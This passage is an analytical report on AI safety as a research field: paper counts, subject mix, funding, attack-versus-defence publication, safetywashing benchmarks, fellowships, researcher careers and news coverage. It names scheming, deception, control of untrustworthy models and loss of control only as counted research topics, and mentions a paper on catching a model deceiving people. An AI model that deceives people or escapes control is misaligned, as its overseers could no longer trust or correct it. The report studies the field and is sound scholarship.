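2. A newer version of the model read the candidates again with much longer instructions and rated how central safety was to each paper. It dropped those in which safety was only a side note, which left 2,182.

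To test the labels, Silva and Oduro gave samples of the papers to a model from a different family. They report κ (kappa), a measure that allows for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The models agreed 98 percent of the time on whether a paper should pass the first step, with a κ of 0.89. They agreed 85 percent of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to pass the second, but κ was only 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 72 percent agreement. One of the two researchers then checked 34 disagreements about the second step and agreed with the original model in 29. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, where both might have been wrong.

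Errors of this kind could noticeably change a year's total, but they are unlikely to explain the trend, because the number of candidates from the first step grew in much the same way as the final list.

The definitions matter more, because Silva and Oduro count attacks on language models as safety but similar attacks on specialised image classifiers as reliability. A researcher who switched from attacking image classifiers to attacking language models would therefore become a safety researcher in their data, even if her methods and aims stayed the same. Language models spread through AI research during these years, so some of the measured growth in safety research must come from such switches, though the counts don't show how much.

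Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model remove irrelevant matches. This left 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, close to Silva and Oduro's total of 6,408.

The two lists of safety papers are nevertheless very different. Silva and Oduro's data included 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety. Silva and Oduro's model classed only 27 percent of these as safety. It classed 31 percent as reliability and 32 percent as general machine learning, often because a paper used the word "safety" in another sense. The two teams agreed much more on ethics, where the model classed 81 percent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers the same way.

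A large part of safety research appears only in blog posts, company reports or preprints, and all three counts leave out most of it. A keyword search of the preprint site arXiv found 351 safety papers from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025. Adding these to the conference papers would count many of them twice.

### What safety papers study

Most conference papers on safety deal with a few subjects that researchers can study by experimenting on existing models.

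| Subject | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how a model works inside) | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training (teaching a model to behave as intended) | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting hostile inputs) | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) | 286 | 422 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't fully check) | 164 | 113 |
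| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of idealised agents) | 27 | 37 |
| Control (limiting the damage an untrustworthy model can do) | 9 | 2 |
| All safety papers, including other subjects | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Subject labels are less reliable than the totals. The two counts share many papers, but one includes more than twice as many on adversarial robustness as the other.

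Few papers in either count deal directly with the dangers that safety advocates warn about most. Silva and Oduro find 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk combined, or 1.3 percent of the safety total. The same subjects make up 4.3 percent in the three-conference count, which includes 2026. Silva and Oduro treat their 28 papers as the field's whole output on catastrophic risk, which is too strict, because a paper that studies the inside of a model in order to catch it deceiving people would count as interpretability.

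### Did donors cause the growth?

Donors do not seem to have paid for most of the growth in safety research, because few recent papers show a connection to them. A search of the three conferences' safety papers checked for authors from known safety groups, fellowships and leading AI companies, and for thanks to known safety funders. It found at least one of these in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, and in 150 (16 percent) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available.

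Known organisations and funders therefore account for only 145 of the 945 additional papers. Donors account for even fewer, because the list includes companies such as Google DeepMind, whose researchers appear on 107 papers across all years. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is thanked in 120 papers, about 5 percent of those searched. The next most frequent philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10.

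The search will have missed some connections because it covered only the first page and the beginning of the acknowledgements. Donors can also influence people they never pay. For example, a student might read a paper from a donor-funded group in 2021, decide to work on the same problem, and publish her own safety paper in 2025 with a government grant. The figures make it unlikely that donors directly paid for most of the new papers, but they don't measure how many would exist if donors had never built up the field.

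The timing suggests that ChatGPT's release was another cause. Safety's share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT made language models famous and gave companies urgent reasons to control their behavior. Researchers could also experiment on capable models without training their own.

Earmarked funding doesn't closely match the number of papers on each subject either. Donors and governments published the amounts of 79 safety grants, totalling $764 million. They labelled only about $1 million of that for interpretability, the most popular subject at the conferences. They also fund interpretability through general grants to laboratories, so the true figure is higher. The interpretability start-up Goodfire raised $50 million from investors.

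### From theory to measurement

Safety research began largely as philosophy and mathematics. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005, studied threats to humanity's long-term future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later tried to work out how an ideal reasoner should make decisions, before anyone knew how to build one. In 2024 the Oxford institute closed, and MIRI turned from technical research to communications and policy.

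A timeline of 323 events in the field's history seems to show the same change. Foundations and strategy make up six of the nine events from 2005 to 2013 (67 percent), but 6 percent of those from 2024 to mid-2026. The early sample is very small, and the totals depend on what people remembered or wrote down. Recent events are also much easier to find.

Conference papers give a better test. Of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted, agent foundations made up 17.6 percent of 34 in 2020 and 0.6 percent of 1,282 in 2025. The number of theoretical papers therefore went from six to about eight, and their share fell because the number of other safety papers grew much faster.

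Mathematical work that clarifies what it means for an agent to accept correction produces no benchmark score to show reviewers. Stanley and his colleagues described the same disadvantage for research on open-endedness, so safety theorists may have more in common with them than the dispute over funding suggests.

But the counts include only accepted papers, so they can't show whether reviewers turned theory away. Theorists may have preferred to write for online forums, where much of this work began. Some may also have changed their minds about what to study. Once powerful AI seemed likely to come from large neural networks, it made sense for people who had only had imaginary agents to study to turn to real networks. Theory may not have lacked money either, since agent foundations received more in earmarked grants per preprint than the average safety subject.

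The type of experimental work also changed between 2020 and 2025. Interpretability and related attempts to understand models fell from 56 to 33 percent of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's data, while work on attacking, defending, testing and restraining models rose from 18 to 60 percent. This gives some support to the complaint that AI research increasingly rewards control. But the 2020 percentages are again based on 34 papers, and the number of papers on understanding models still grew from 19 to about 417.

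### Whose harms count as safety

Silva and Oduro report that 94 percent of safety papers use automated metrics, which are scores a computer can calculate, such as the percentage of harmful requests a model refuses. Ethics papers use them less often, at 69 percent, but are far more likely to study people or systems in use. About 10 percent of ethics papers include a study with human participants, compared with about 1 percent of safety papers. Audits of systems appear in 4.9 percent of ethics papers and 0.4 percent of safety papers.

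An automated score can measure how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, but not what happens to patients whose hospital relies on it, or whether it treats some of them worse than others. Researchers found some of the best-known cases of racial bias by examining systems already in use, such as a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care.

Silva and Oduro connect this narrow evidence to the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that modern Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he stood for everyone. In their view, AI safety researchers do something similar when they call some harms catastrophes and others bias. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers in their sample mention race in the abstract, and none names Black communities. Of 254 papers with a substantial focus on race, only three describe the harm in the language of safety.

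Part of this follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro told the model to classify most work on social bias as ethics, so little of it could be counted as safety. They acknowledge this and offer evidence that depends less on their classes, such as the words that papers use and the conferences where they appear. But calling racial harm an ethics problem may reflect a division of labour, like the one between doctors who treat infections and doctors who treat injuries, rather than a view that it is less serious.

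Silva and Oduro answer that it matters whether a harm is labelled safety or ethics. Many AI companies publish frameworks that define when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. These usually cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most contain no threshold for discrimination. The chipmaker Nvidia and the AI company Cohere are exceptions. A harm labelled ethics may therefore be studied in many papers without companies being obliged to act on it.

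Another reply is that the dangers differ in scale. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that other issues would not matter if everyone were extinct. They object that people who define catastrophe tend to choose the disasters they fear for themselves. Yet extinction would kill Black people too, so research that prevents it would protect them even if no paper mentioned them. This argument is weaker for everyday safety tools. Several papers in Silva and Oduro's data found that toxic language filters and similar measures harmed speakers of African American English, and the researchers presented these findings as ethics research.

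Roytburg and Miller use the term "distraction argument" for the ethics camp's charge that safety distracts from present harms. They present it alongside a complaint from engineers that calls for justice are often too vague to build into a model.

The paper counts don't show safety growing at the expense of ethics. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed at around 5 to 7 percent of the total. Over the six years, ethics had almost twice as many papers as safety. Safety overtook ethics in 2025 by only 69 papers, and slightly different rules for borderline cases could erase that lead. Without the three conferences devoted to ethics and society, the 2025 gap is much wider, with 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers, so looking only at the main technical conferences makes ethics seem a smaller field than it is. The counts don't measure political attention or company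 money, where the argument that safety distracts from ethics might still be right.

Roytburg and Miller want AI safety and AI ethics researchers to work together. For instance, interpretability methods could help auditors find out why a model discriminates, and ethics researchers know how to involve the public in deciding what values a model should follow. Roytburg and Miller report that among researchers with at least two papers, 83 percent of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics. But about half of those researchers had published work with terms from both fields, so the fields are less separate than one might conclude from collaborations alone.

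The links between AI safety and AI ethics seem fragile. The best-connected 1 percent of researchers lie on 58 percent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. Assigning the safety and ethics labels at random in the same network gave 53 percent, so most of that concentration comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general.

### Attacks and defences

Researchers can help protect AI systems by finding new ways to attack them or by developing defences. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) argues that the field rewards work on attacks more. He classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

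That ratio depends on which reviews are included. One review, on attacks against models whose inner workings are hidden, cites 172 papers on attacks and 5 on defences. Another, on mathematically guaranteed robustness, cites 19 on attacks and 162 on defences. Counting repeated citations, the 16 reviews together give a ratio of 1.40. Leaving out the review of hidden models lowers it to 1.10, while leaving out the one on guarantees instead raises it to 1.92.

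Zhang also reports an average ratio of 2.15 attack papers per defence paper in other surveys, which exaggerates the imbalance. If one survey had five attack papers for each defence paper and another had the reverse, the average of 5 and 0.2 would be 2.6, even though the two surveys balanced out. The surveys cite 42 attack papers and 29 defence papers on average, a ratio of about 1.4.

Attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 2.1 to 1 at security conferences, while the cited papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR leaned slightly towards defences. If the only reason were that attacks are easier to invent, one would expect them to dominate everywhere, so the habits of each research community probably matter too.

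Zhang explains why attacks can be easier to publish. An attack only has to work once, perhaps on one version of one model under favourable conditions. Reviewers expect a defence to hold against many attacks, including ones designed to defeat it, without making the model slow or useless. A later paper can also break a defence and discredit it, whereas an attack still counts as a discovery after someone fixes the weakness.

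Zhang takes seriously the view that a young field needs to find its weaknesses before it can repair them. He finds this less convincing for older subjects, such as altered images that fool a classifier, which researchers have studied for more than a decade. Many defences may also exist but stay secret, because companies have good reason to protect their models but little reason to publish how they do it. Zhang didn't measure how reviewers treat attacks and defences of equal quality, so his counts are consistent with biased rewards but can't establish them.

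Some of the safety papers at AI conferences show a similar pattern. Silva and Oduro found 422 papers on red-teaming and 124 on safeguards. But many of the 398 papers they found on alignment training also try to make models safer, so the balance between attack and defence depends on whether training counts as a defence.

### Capabilities research under another name

Some safety papers may mainly make AI more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test for this, using benchmarks researchers had used to claim progress in safety. If a model's score on such a benchmark rises whenever the model becomes more capable, a company could train a bigger model and advertise it as safer.

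Ren and colleagues gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings. For n models without ties, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

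If the two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90 percent. Pairs of ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent, which gives a sense of what counts as high. In the results below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
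|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

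About half the benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Scores on some of the others got worse as models improved, so progress in AI doesn't necessarily bring safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) explains that GPT-5 can be more dangerous than the much older GPT-2 because the knowledge that makes it a good chemistry tutor also lets it help design a weapon.

A safety paper can still have value despite a high correlation. TruthfulQA may measure something that matters for safety, and larger models may be better at it. In that case, Ren and colleagues point out, safety researchers would do more good by working on problems that won't go away as models grow. A researcher can also make a single model more truthful without making it better at mathematics, and a comparison of 26 models is weak evidence about that kind of work. Ren and colleagues respond that people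 soon ignore such careful uses of a benchmark once it becomes popular.

Ren and colleagues give three reasons why capabilities work might be labeled as safety research. Readers assume that anything from a safety team is about safety, companies want to look responsible, and applicants want to please funders who care about safety. All three are plausible, but the researchers didn't measure how often any of them happens. Few of the recent conference papers acknowledge a safety funder, so the desire for such grants probably explains only a small part of the growth.

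The models in the 2024 test are now old, and newer safety benchmarks often test agents that use tools and carry out tasks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) cites a comparison of 12 models on four such benchmarks, in which the safety rankings largely differed from one benchmark to another. A developer could therefore choose the benchmark that makes its model look safest, even if none of the four simply measured capability.

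Both conference counts seem to leave out most research on training with human preferences, a method companies adopted for their products. A search for preprints on this and related methods found 25 from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025, far more than either count includes under alignment training. Removing every paper the three-conference count does include on alignment training and scalable oversight, the subjects most open to Ren and colleagues' criticism, would cut its safety papers by 27 percent. If the mix of subjects in 2026 matched that of the whole period, safety's share that year would fall from 8.3 percent to about 6.1 percent.

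## Jobs, fellowships and the choice of a research topic

Doctoral students do much of the work behind AI papers, so a field that can't attract them will stay small even if nobody objects to it. They have to choose a subject years before they know who will be hiring. Their choice depends on what an adviser can fund, what they can publish before they graduate, which employers want them and how much those employers pay.

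### Choosing a topic during a doctorate

A student might be choosing between studying how an existing language model works inside and building an artificial world to see what evolves there. Her adviser will probably prefer the project closer to a grant he already has, since a change of direction could put the grant's renewal at risk.

A company can take over part of the adviser's role. Parekh's newsletter *AI* quotes a report that Meta sometimes lets students in London, Paris and Tel Aviv work at FAIR, one of its AI laboratories, while they study for a doctorate at a local university. Some of the researchers who wrote the first paper on Llama, Meta's family of language models, came through this scheme. As with other company support, participants presumably need a project that interests Meta.

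The student can also test an idea about an existing model within months and try another if it fails. The artificial world might take two years to build, so she could have one paper when she applies for jobs while a classmate has five. Any slow project has this disadvantage, including mathematical work on safe agents.

Employers seem to reward papers at AI conferences. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) matched about 150,000 people who had published computer science papers with their online job profiles. For each additional AI paper published before graduating, the chance of working at one of six large technology companies was 0.5 percentage points higher, a difference equal to about 7 percent of the average chance. AI papers predicted university jobs less well than papers in other areas of computer science.

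Students who already want company jobs may simply be more likely to choose AI. To separate the effect of a paper from the ambitions of its author, the economists, like Wang, used ICLR's public record of accepted and rejected papers. They followed about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020 and calculated:

effect of acceptance = (change in the share of accepted authors at top companies) − (change in the share of similar rejected authors there)

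For example, if the first share rose from 5 to 15 percent and the second from 5 to 10 percent, the effect would be 5 percentage points. The economists gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in reviewers' scores, demographics and job history. They found that acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top company by 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate).

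This is good evidence that a single conference decision can change a career. It depends on the assumption that the two groups' careers would otherwise have developed in parallel. Rejected authors could also submit the same paper elsewhere, which would make the measured effect smaller. The submissions predate ChatGPT and cover every subject at the conference, so the result doesn't show that a paper on artificial evolution helps as much as one on language models. It may help less, since Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, found that researchers in deep learning were more likely than others to move to industry.

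Among students, having a paper accepted made men more likely to join a top company and women more likely to get a tenure-track job, the usual path to a permanent university post. Miserocchi and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### How many new doctorates go to industry

It is often said that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs go into industry. That matches the 2020 results of the Taulbee Survey, in which the Computing Research Association asks university departments in the United States and Canada where their graduates went. The counts below come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which charts the survey's results, and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

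| Year | Industry | Academia | All three sectors, with government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 154 | 49% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 219 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 362 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 442 | 65% |

Industry's share of these graduates has fallen since 2022, even though companies hired eight more in 2024 than in 2022, because the number who went to universities rose by 66. Stanford HAI argues that this challenges the idea of an academic brain drain. It may be too early to tell, because the counts don't separate permanent university posts from temporary ones, and some of the new postdocs may join companies later.

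Including graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation lowers industry's share in 2024 from 65 to about 63 percent. Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada* puts the response rate of the surveyed departments between 61 and 83 percent since 2004, so a change of a few points from one year to the next may mean little.

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, found that 68 percent of AI researchers in the United States worked in industry in 2019, up from 48 percent in 2001. They counted researchers of all ages, not just new graduates, and defined "industry" as any employer outside higher education, which would include a non-profit that employs safety researchers, such as Redwood Research.

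Across computer science, Miserocchi and colleagues found that 47 percent of people who earned doctorates in 2020 were working in academia three years later, down from 61 percent of those who graduated in 2005.

### What companies pay, and whom they attract

Akcigit and colleagues linked publications to US payroll records for 42,000 AI researchers. Between 2001 and 2021, annual pay at the 99th percentile rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, so the gap grew fivefold. These figures are in 2015 dollars and exclude unexercised stock options.

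Average pay for academic AI researchers rose from $73,000 to $87,000 but fell 22 percent after adjusting for inflation. Part of the fall is probably due to a growing number of doctoral students and part-time teachers in the data, so a typical professor did not necessarily take a pay cut of that size.

Offers to a few star researchers have since become much larger. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, mentions a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. The average gain is more useful to a student choosing a topic. The earnings of researchers who moved permanently to industry rose by 63 percent compared with those of similar people who changed jobs within academia.

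Young researchers leave academia for industry most often. About 4.4 percent of academic AI researchers under 40 did so in 2010 and 6.6 percent in 2021. After 2017, the growth came from moves to companies that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees, while moves to smaller or younger companies stayed flat. The data end before the recent investment in companies such as Recursive, so they can't show whether start-ups now attract more of these researchers.

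*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), by Jurowetzki, Hain, Wirtz and Bianchini, found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave for industry. Schneier and Sanders cite its most striking estimate, that such researchers were 100 times more likely to move in the following year. But this estimate compares some of the most cited researchers, about five years into their careers, with ten-year veterans who have average citations, so it combines the effects of age and reputation. A ratio can also make a small chance sound large. If a veteran had a 0.05 percent chance of leaving in a given year (an invented figure), the younger researcher would have a 5 percent chance.

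Researchers who leave for industry publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues found that moving to industry reduced a researcher's annual papers by 65 percent and increased patents more than sixfold, again compared with people who moved between universities. Miserocchi and colleagues found that, five years after the move, researchers who joined top companies were publishing 46 percent fewer AI papers and 65 percent fewer papers in other areas of computer science than those who took tenure-track jobs.

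Their highly cited work also shifted towards AI, and Jurowetzki and his co-authors report that movers' research tends to become less novel. Company jobs therefore seem to both reduce and narrow what researchers publish. These studies don't cover unpublished work, though, so a researcher could still be exploring freely inside a company, within the limits of its yearly targets.

By a rough estimate, universities lose about 1,050 AI papers a year and nearly 2,000 in other areas because researchers choose top companies over academic posts. Miserocchi and colleagues treat this estimate cautiously because researchers who hope to be hired may publish more than usual just before they move, which would exaggerate the later drop in their output.

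### The training route into safety

AI safety has training programmes that take people from other subjects, or straight from a first degree, and pay them to do research. The best-documented is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which places about 120 fellows in each cohort with about 100 mentors. The mentors come from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from non-profits such as Redwood Research. Fellows in summer 2026 had 12 weeks to work on a project.

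MATS announced in its call for autumn 2026 that it is moving to three cohorts a year. If each cohort takes 120 people, MATS will train 360 a year, not far below the 442 new AI doctorates counted in 2024. A fellowship is much shorter than a doctorate, but 360 a year is still a large intake for one subject.

Fellows don't need a doctorate. In utilistrutil's *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), 40 percent of alumni had a bachelor's degree when they took part, 40 percent a master's and 20 percent a doctorate. Many of them therefore had less to lose by changing research topic than a scientist who has spent ten years building a reputation.

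MATS fellows don't have complete freedom over their topic. They apply to research tracks, each with its own agenda and mentors, so they choose among subjects that established researchers already want to pursue. At the end of the first phase, they can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months. According to MATS, about 75 percent continue, and the decision depends on the mentor's endorsement and on reviewers who assess the project without knowing whose it is. A more recent post puts the share at over 80 percent.

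Anthropic's fellowship pays more, at $3,850 a week for four months with a possible extension, but Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows. According to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, each fellow also gets about $15,000 a month for computing and works on an experimental project that fits Anthropic's research priorities. Over four months, the stipend and computing come to about $127,000 per fellow. Anthropic accepts people regardless of experience and expects them to produce a public result, such as a paper.

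| Position | Pay | Equivalent for a full year |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student in computer science, Harvard | $4,205 a month | $50,000 |
| MATS fellow, summer 2026 | $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus housing and meals | $65,000 |
| MATS fellow, extension | $7,680 a month | $92,000 |
| Anthropic fellow | $3,850 a week | $200,000 |

The Harvard figure comes from the report that Parekh quotes. A doctoral student gets several years of funding and a degree, while a fellow may have to look for work after a few months. Still, someone with a new bachelor's degree can earn about four times as much on the Anthropic programme as on a doctoral stipend, and the programme also provides a substantial computing budget.

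### What happens to the fellows

MATS said when advertising its summer 2026 programme that about 80 percent of alumni were working directly in AI safety or security and that around 10 percent had co-founded safety start-ups. It had trained 446 fellows in four years, and they had co-authored more than 150 papers. On a newer page, MATS says that 75 percent of pre-2026 alumni work in the field and reports over 215 publications.

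Over 80 percent of the fellows in one earlier cohort of Anthropic's programme produced papers. According to an unofficial summary, *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, over 40 percent of the first cohort joined the company full-time. If this is right, the programme is partly a way for Anthropic to assess potential employees.

These numbers are hard to collect and come mostly from organisations that want people to apply. MATS received 123 replies to a 2025 alumni survey, mainly from recent cohorts, and warns that respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful. Even a perfect count would not show how many alumni owe their jobs to the programme, because applicants already want to work on safety and mentors choose the most promising ones.

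Open-ended AI has few known jobs by comparison. Recursive, Discovery Loop and Stanley's team have about 77 people in total, fewer than a single MATS cohort. A student interested in open-endedness can write to a researcher she admires or apply to the universities behind the BOLD laboratory. Both can work well, but writing to a researcher takes confidence and some luck.

### Fashion or shortage

The fellowships may draw talented people into a fashionable subject. A new graduate with only a mild interest in safety may choose it because the programme offers money, well-known mentors and a good chance of a paper within months. She may then absorb the field's assumptions from the people who train her. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), describe career advice, online forums and prize competitions as part of how the safety community sustains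 itself and its ideas. Members may still hold those ideas sincerely, since people often enter a field through friends and advisers and then find good reasons to stay.

Alternatively, fellowships may help correct a shortage of researchers. MATS calls reducing the risks of powerful AI one of the world's most "talent-constrained challenges." Companies have less commercial reason to prevent harm to outsiders, so someone who wants to work on catastrophic risks may have to turn down a better-paid job. A stipend makes this easier to afford.

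The second reading depends on whether capabilities jobs pay more than safety jobs. Some safety researchers work at the same companies as capabilities researchers, and the payroll records don't separate the two groups. The records do show that companies pay much more than universities, which could draw people away from academic work on both safety and artificial life. Anthropic's stipend shows that a company will pay well to train safety researchers, at least when it can choose their projects and hire some of them afterwards.

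Researchers care about publishing as well as pay. Schneier and Sanders cite evidence that industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20 percent lower than those of comparable jobs that forbid it. Safety fellowships encourage publication, so they may attract people who could earn more elsewhere, and a laboratory for open-ended research could do the same.

The Georgetown research centre CSET surveyed 254 people with recent AI doctorates from leading American universities. Asked why they had chosen to study in the United States, 82 percent gave the quality of education as a top reason and 48 percent gave future job opportunities. This is only indirect evidence about how students choose research topics, but it suggests that many think about jobs before they begin their studies.

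Deciding between the two readings would require knowing what the fellows would have done without the programme. Suppose that out of 100 fellows, 60 would have gone into capabilities research, 30 into safety anyway and 10 into open-ended research. The programme would then have added 70 people to safety, most of them from better-funded work, which fits the reading that it repairs a shortage. But open-ended research would have lost 10 people, more than Stanley's whole team of nine. A programme could do what its supporters hope and still noticeably harm a very small field.

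These numbers are invented, but MATS could collect real ones by following applicants who narrowly missed a place and comparing them with those who narrowly got one. The economists used a similar method with ICLR papers. Until 2026, each research stream reviewed its own applicants, which made such comparisons harder. MATS first centralised the review for the summer 2026 cohort, so the applicants it rejected then could make a good comparison group in a few years.

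## What press attention does to research priorities

News coverage could affect AI research because students may choose subjects they have read about, and politicians may fund work on problems that worry voters. When heavy press coverage leads people to think a topic is important, communication researchers call it agenda-setting. If this applies to research funding, frequent stories about human extinction should increase funding for safety research, and stories about discrimination should do the same for AI ethics.

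### What AI news is about

Extinction is a minor topic in AI news. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from news sites in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, they identified 16,312 articles that described at least one harm and sorted the harms into categories.

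| Category | Examples | Share of articles describing a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, emotional harm | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual images made without consent | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

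The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one article can describe several harms. Existential risk appears in about 1,180 articles, or less than 3 percent of all the AI articles in the sample.

Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 harms by hand and agreed almost completely, but GPT-4o put 14.6 percent of these harms in a clearly wrong category. Allaham and his colleagues therefore reported only the six of twelve categories in which the model had found at least 70 percent of the relevant harms. The sample leaves out many paywalled newspapers.

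Safety looks more prominent when it is defined more broadly. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covered six countries using the same news database and period, but a different list of harms. In the United States, 20.0 percent of articles mentioned failures or limitations of AI systems, almost the same as the 20.2 percent that mentioned discrimination or toxic content. However, the failures category includes systems that work badly as well as systems that escape control. Economic and environmental harm (37.3 percent) and deliberate misuse (31.1 percent) were mentioned more often.

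Coverage of AI risk has also grown quickly. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched The Wall Street Journal for articles that contained both an AI term and a word such as "risk", "threat" or "fear". Their share of the newspaper's output rose from 0.31 percent in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025. Some of these articles will have mentioned AI and an unrelated risk, such as a fall in share prices.

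Shen then used software to group the articles into 18 topics, dropped four that had little to do with harm from AI, and matched the rest to a standard list of risks. None of the remaining topics matched system safety or discrimination. The newspaper did cover such dangers. For example, one headline Shen quotes is about an AI pioneer's fear of human extinction. But these stories were apparently too few, or too mixed with other subjects, to form a separate topic.

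Companies supply much of the news about AI. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen and Nielsen, examined eight months of coverage in six British news outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, nearly 60 percent of the articles concerned companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

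This coverage can be favourable. In a hand count of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies, Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) found that 47 percent were positive and 32 percent neutral. American newspapers may be more careful. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, 2026) examined 208 articles from three leading dailies in the year before generative AI took off, and found that they were mostly cautious and covered current uses more than speculative futures. It also found that articles were more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or sellers.

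Emphasising safety doesn't seem to get a company more coverage. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* puts OpenAI's share of coverage of AI companies in 2025 at 22 percent and Anthropic's at 4 percent, although Anthropic presents itself as the more careful of the two. Carma sells media analysis, and its count of 12,000 articles predates the incidents of 2026.

None of these studies reports what share of coverage goes to basic research. The closest figure is from Brennen and Nielsen's count of sources, about a sixth of whom were academics. AI news tends to follow announcements, as SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* describes, and this probably puts basic research at a disadvantage. A laboratory that spends two years building an artificial world may have nothing to announce until the end.

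### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics say that stories about extinction take attention and money away from harms that AI already causes. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made this case in Scientific American in 2023. They wanted policy to rest on relevant research and complained that too much published AI research comes from companies or from academic groups with disproportionate industry funding.

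Other critics are more concerned about power. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff. In their view, predictions of a superintelligent takeover distract the public and regulators from the few companies gaining control of money and computing power.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits the distraction argument into two steps. Talk of extinction is supposed to produce effects such as more hype and investment in AI and more prominence for technology executives, and these effects are supposed to draw attention away from present harms. The paper questions both steps. ChatGPT could have caused the investment, and the investment could then have made people more worried about extinction. Even if the talk did increase investment, people could still work on present harms.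 The paper accepts, however, that executives who oppose regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract from those harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on members of the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and those in the second were half American and half British.

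Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks, one read about immediate harms, one read about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. The second and third experiments also asked how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

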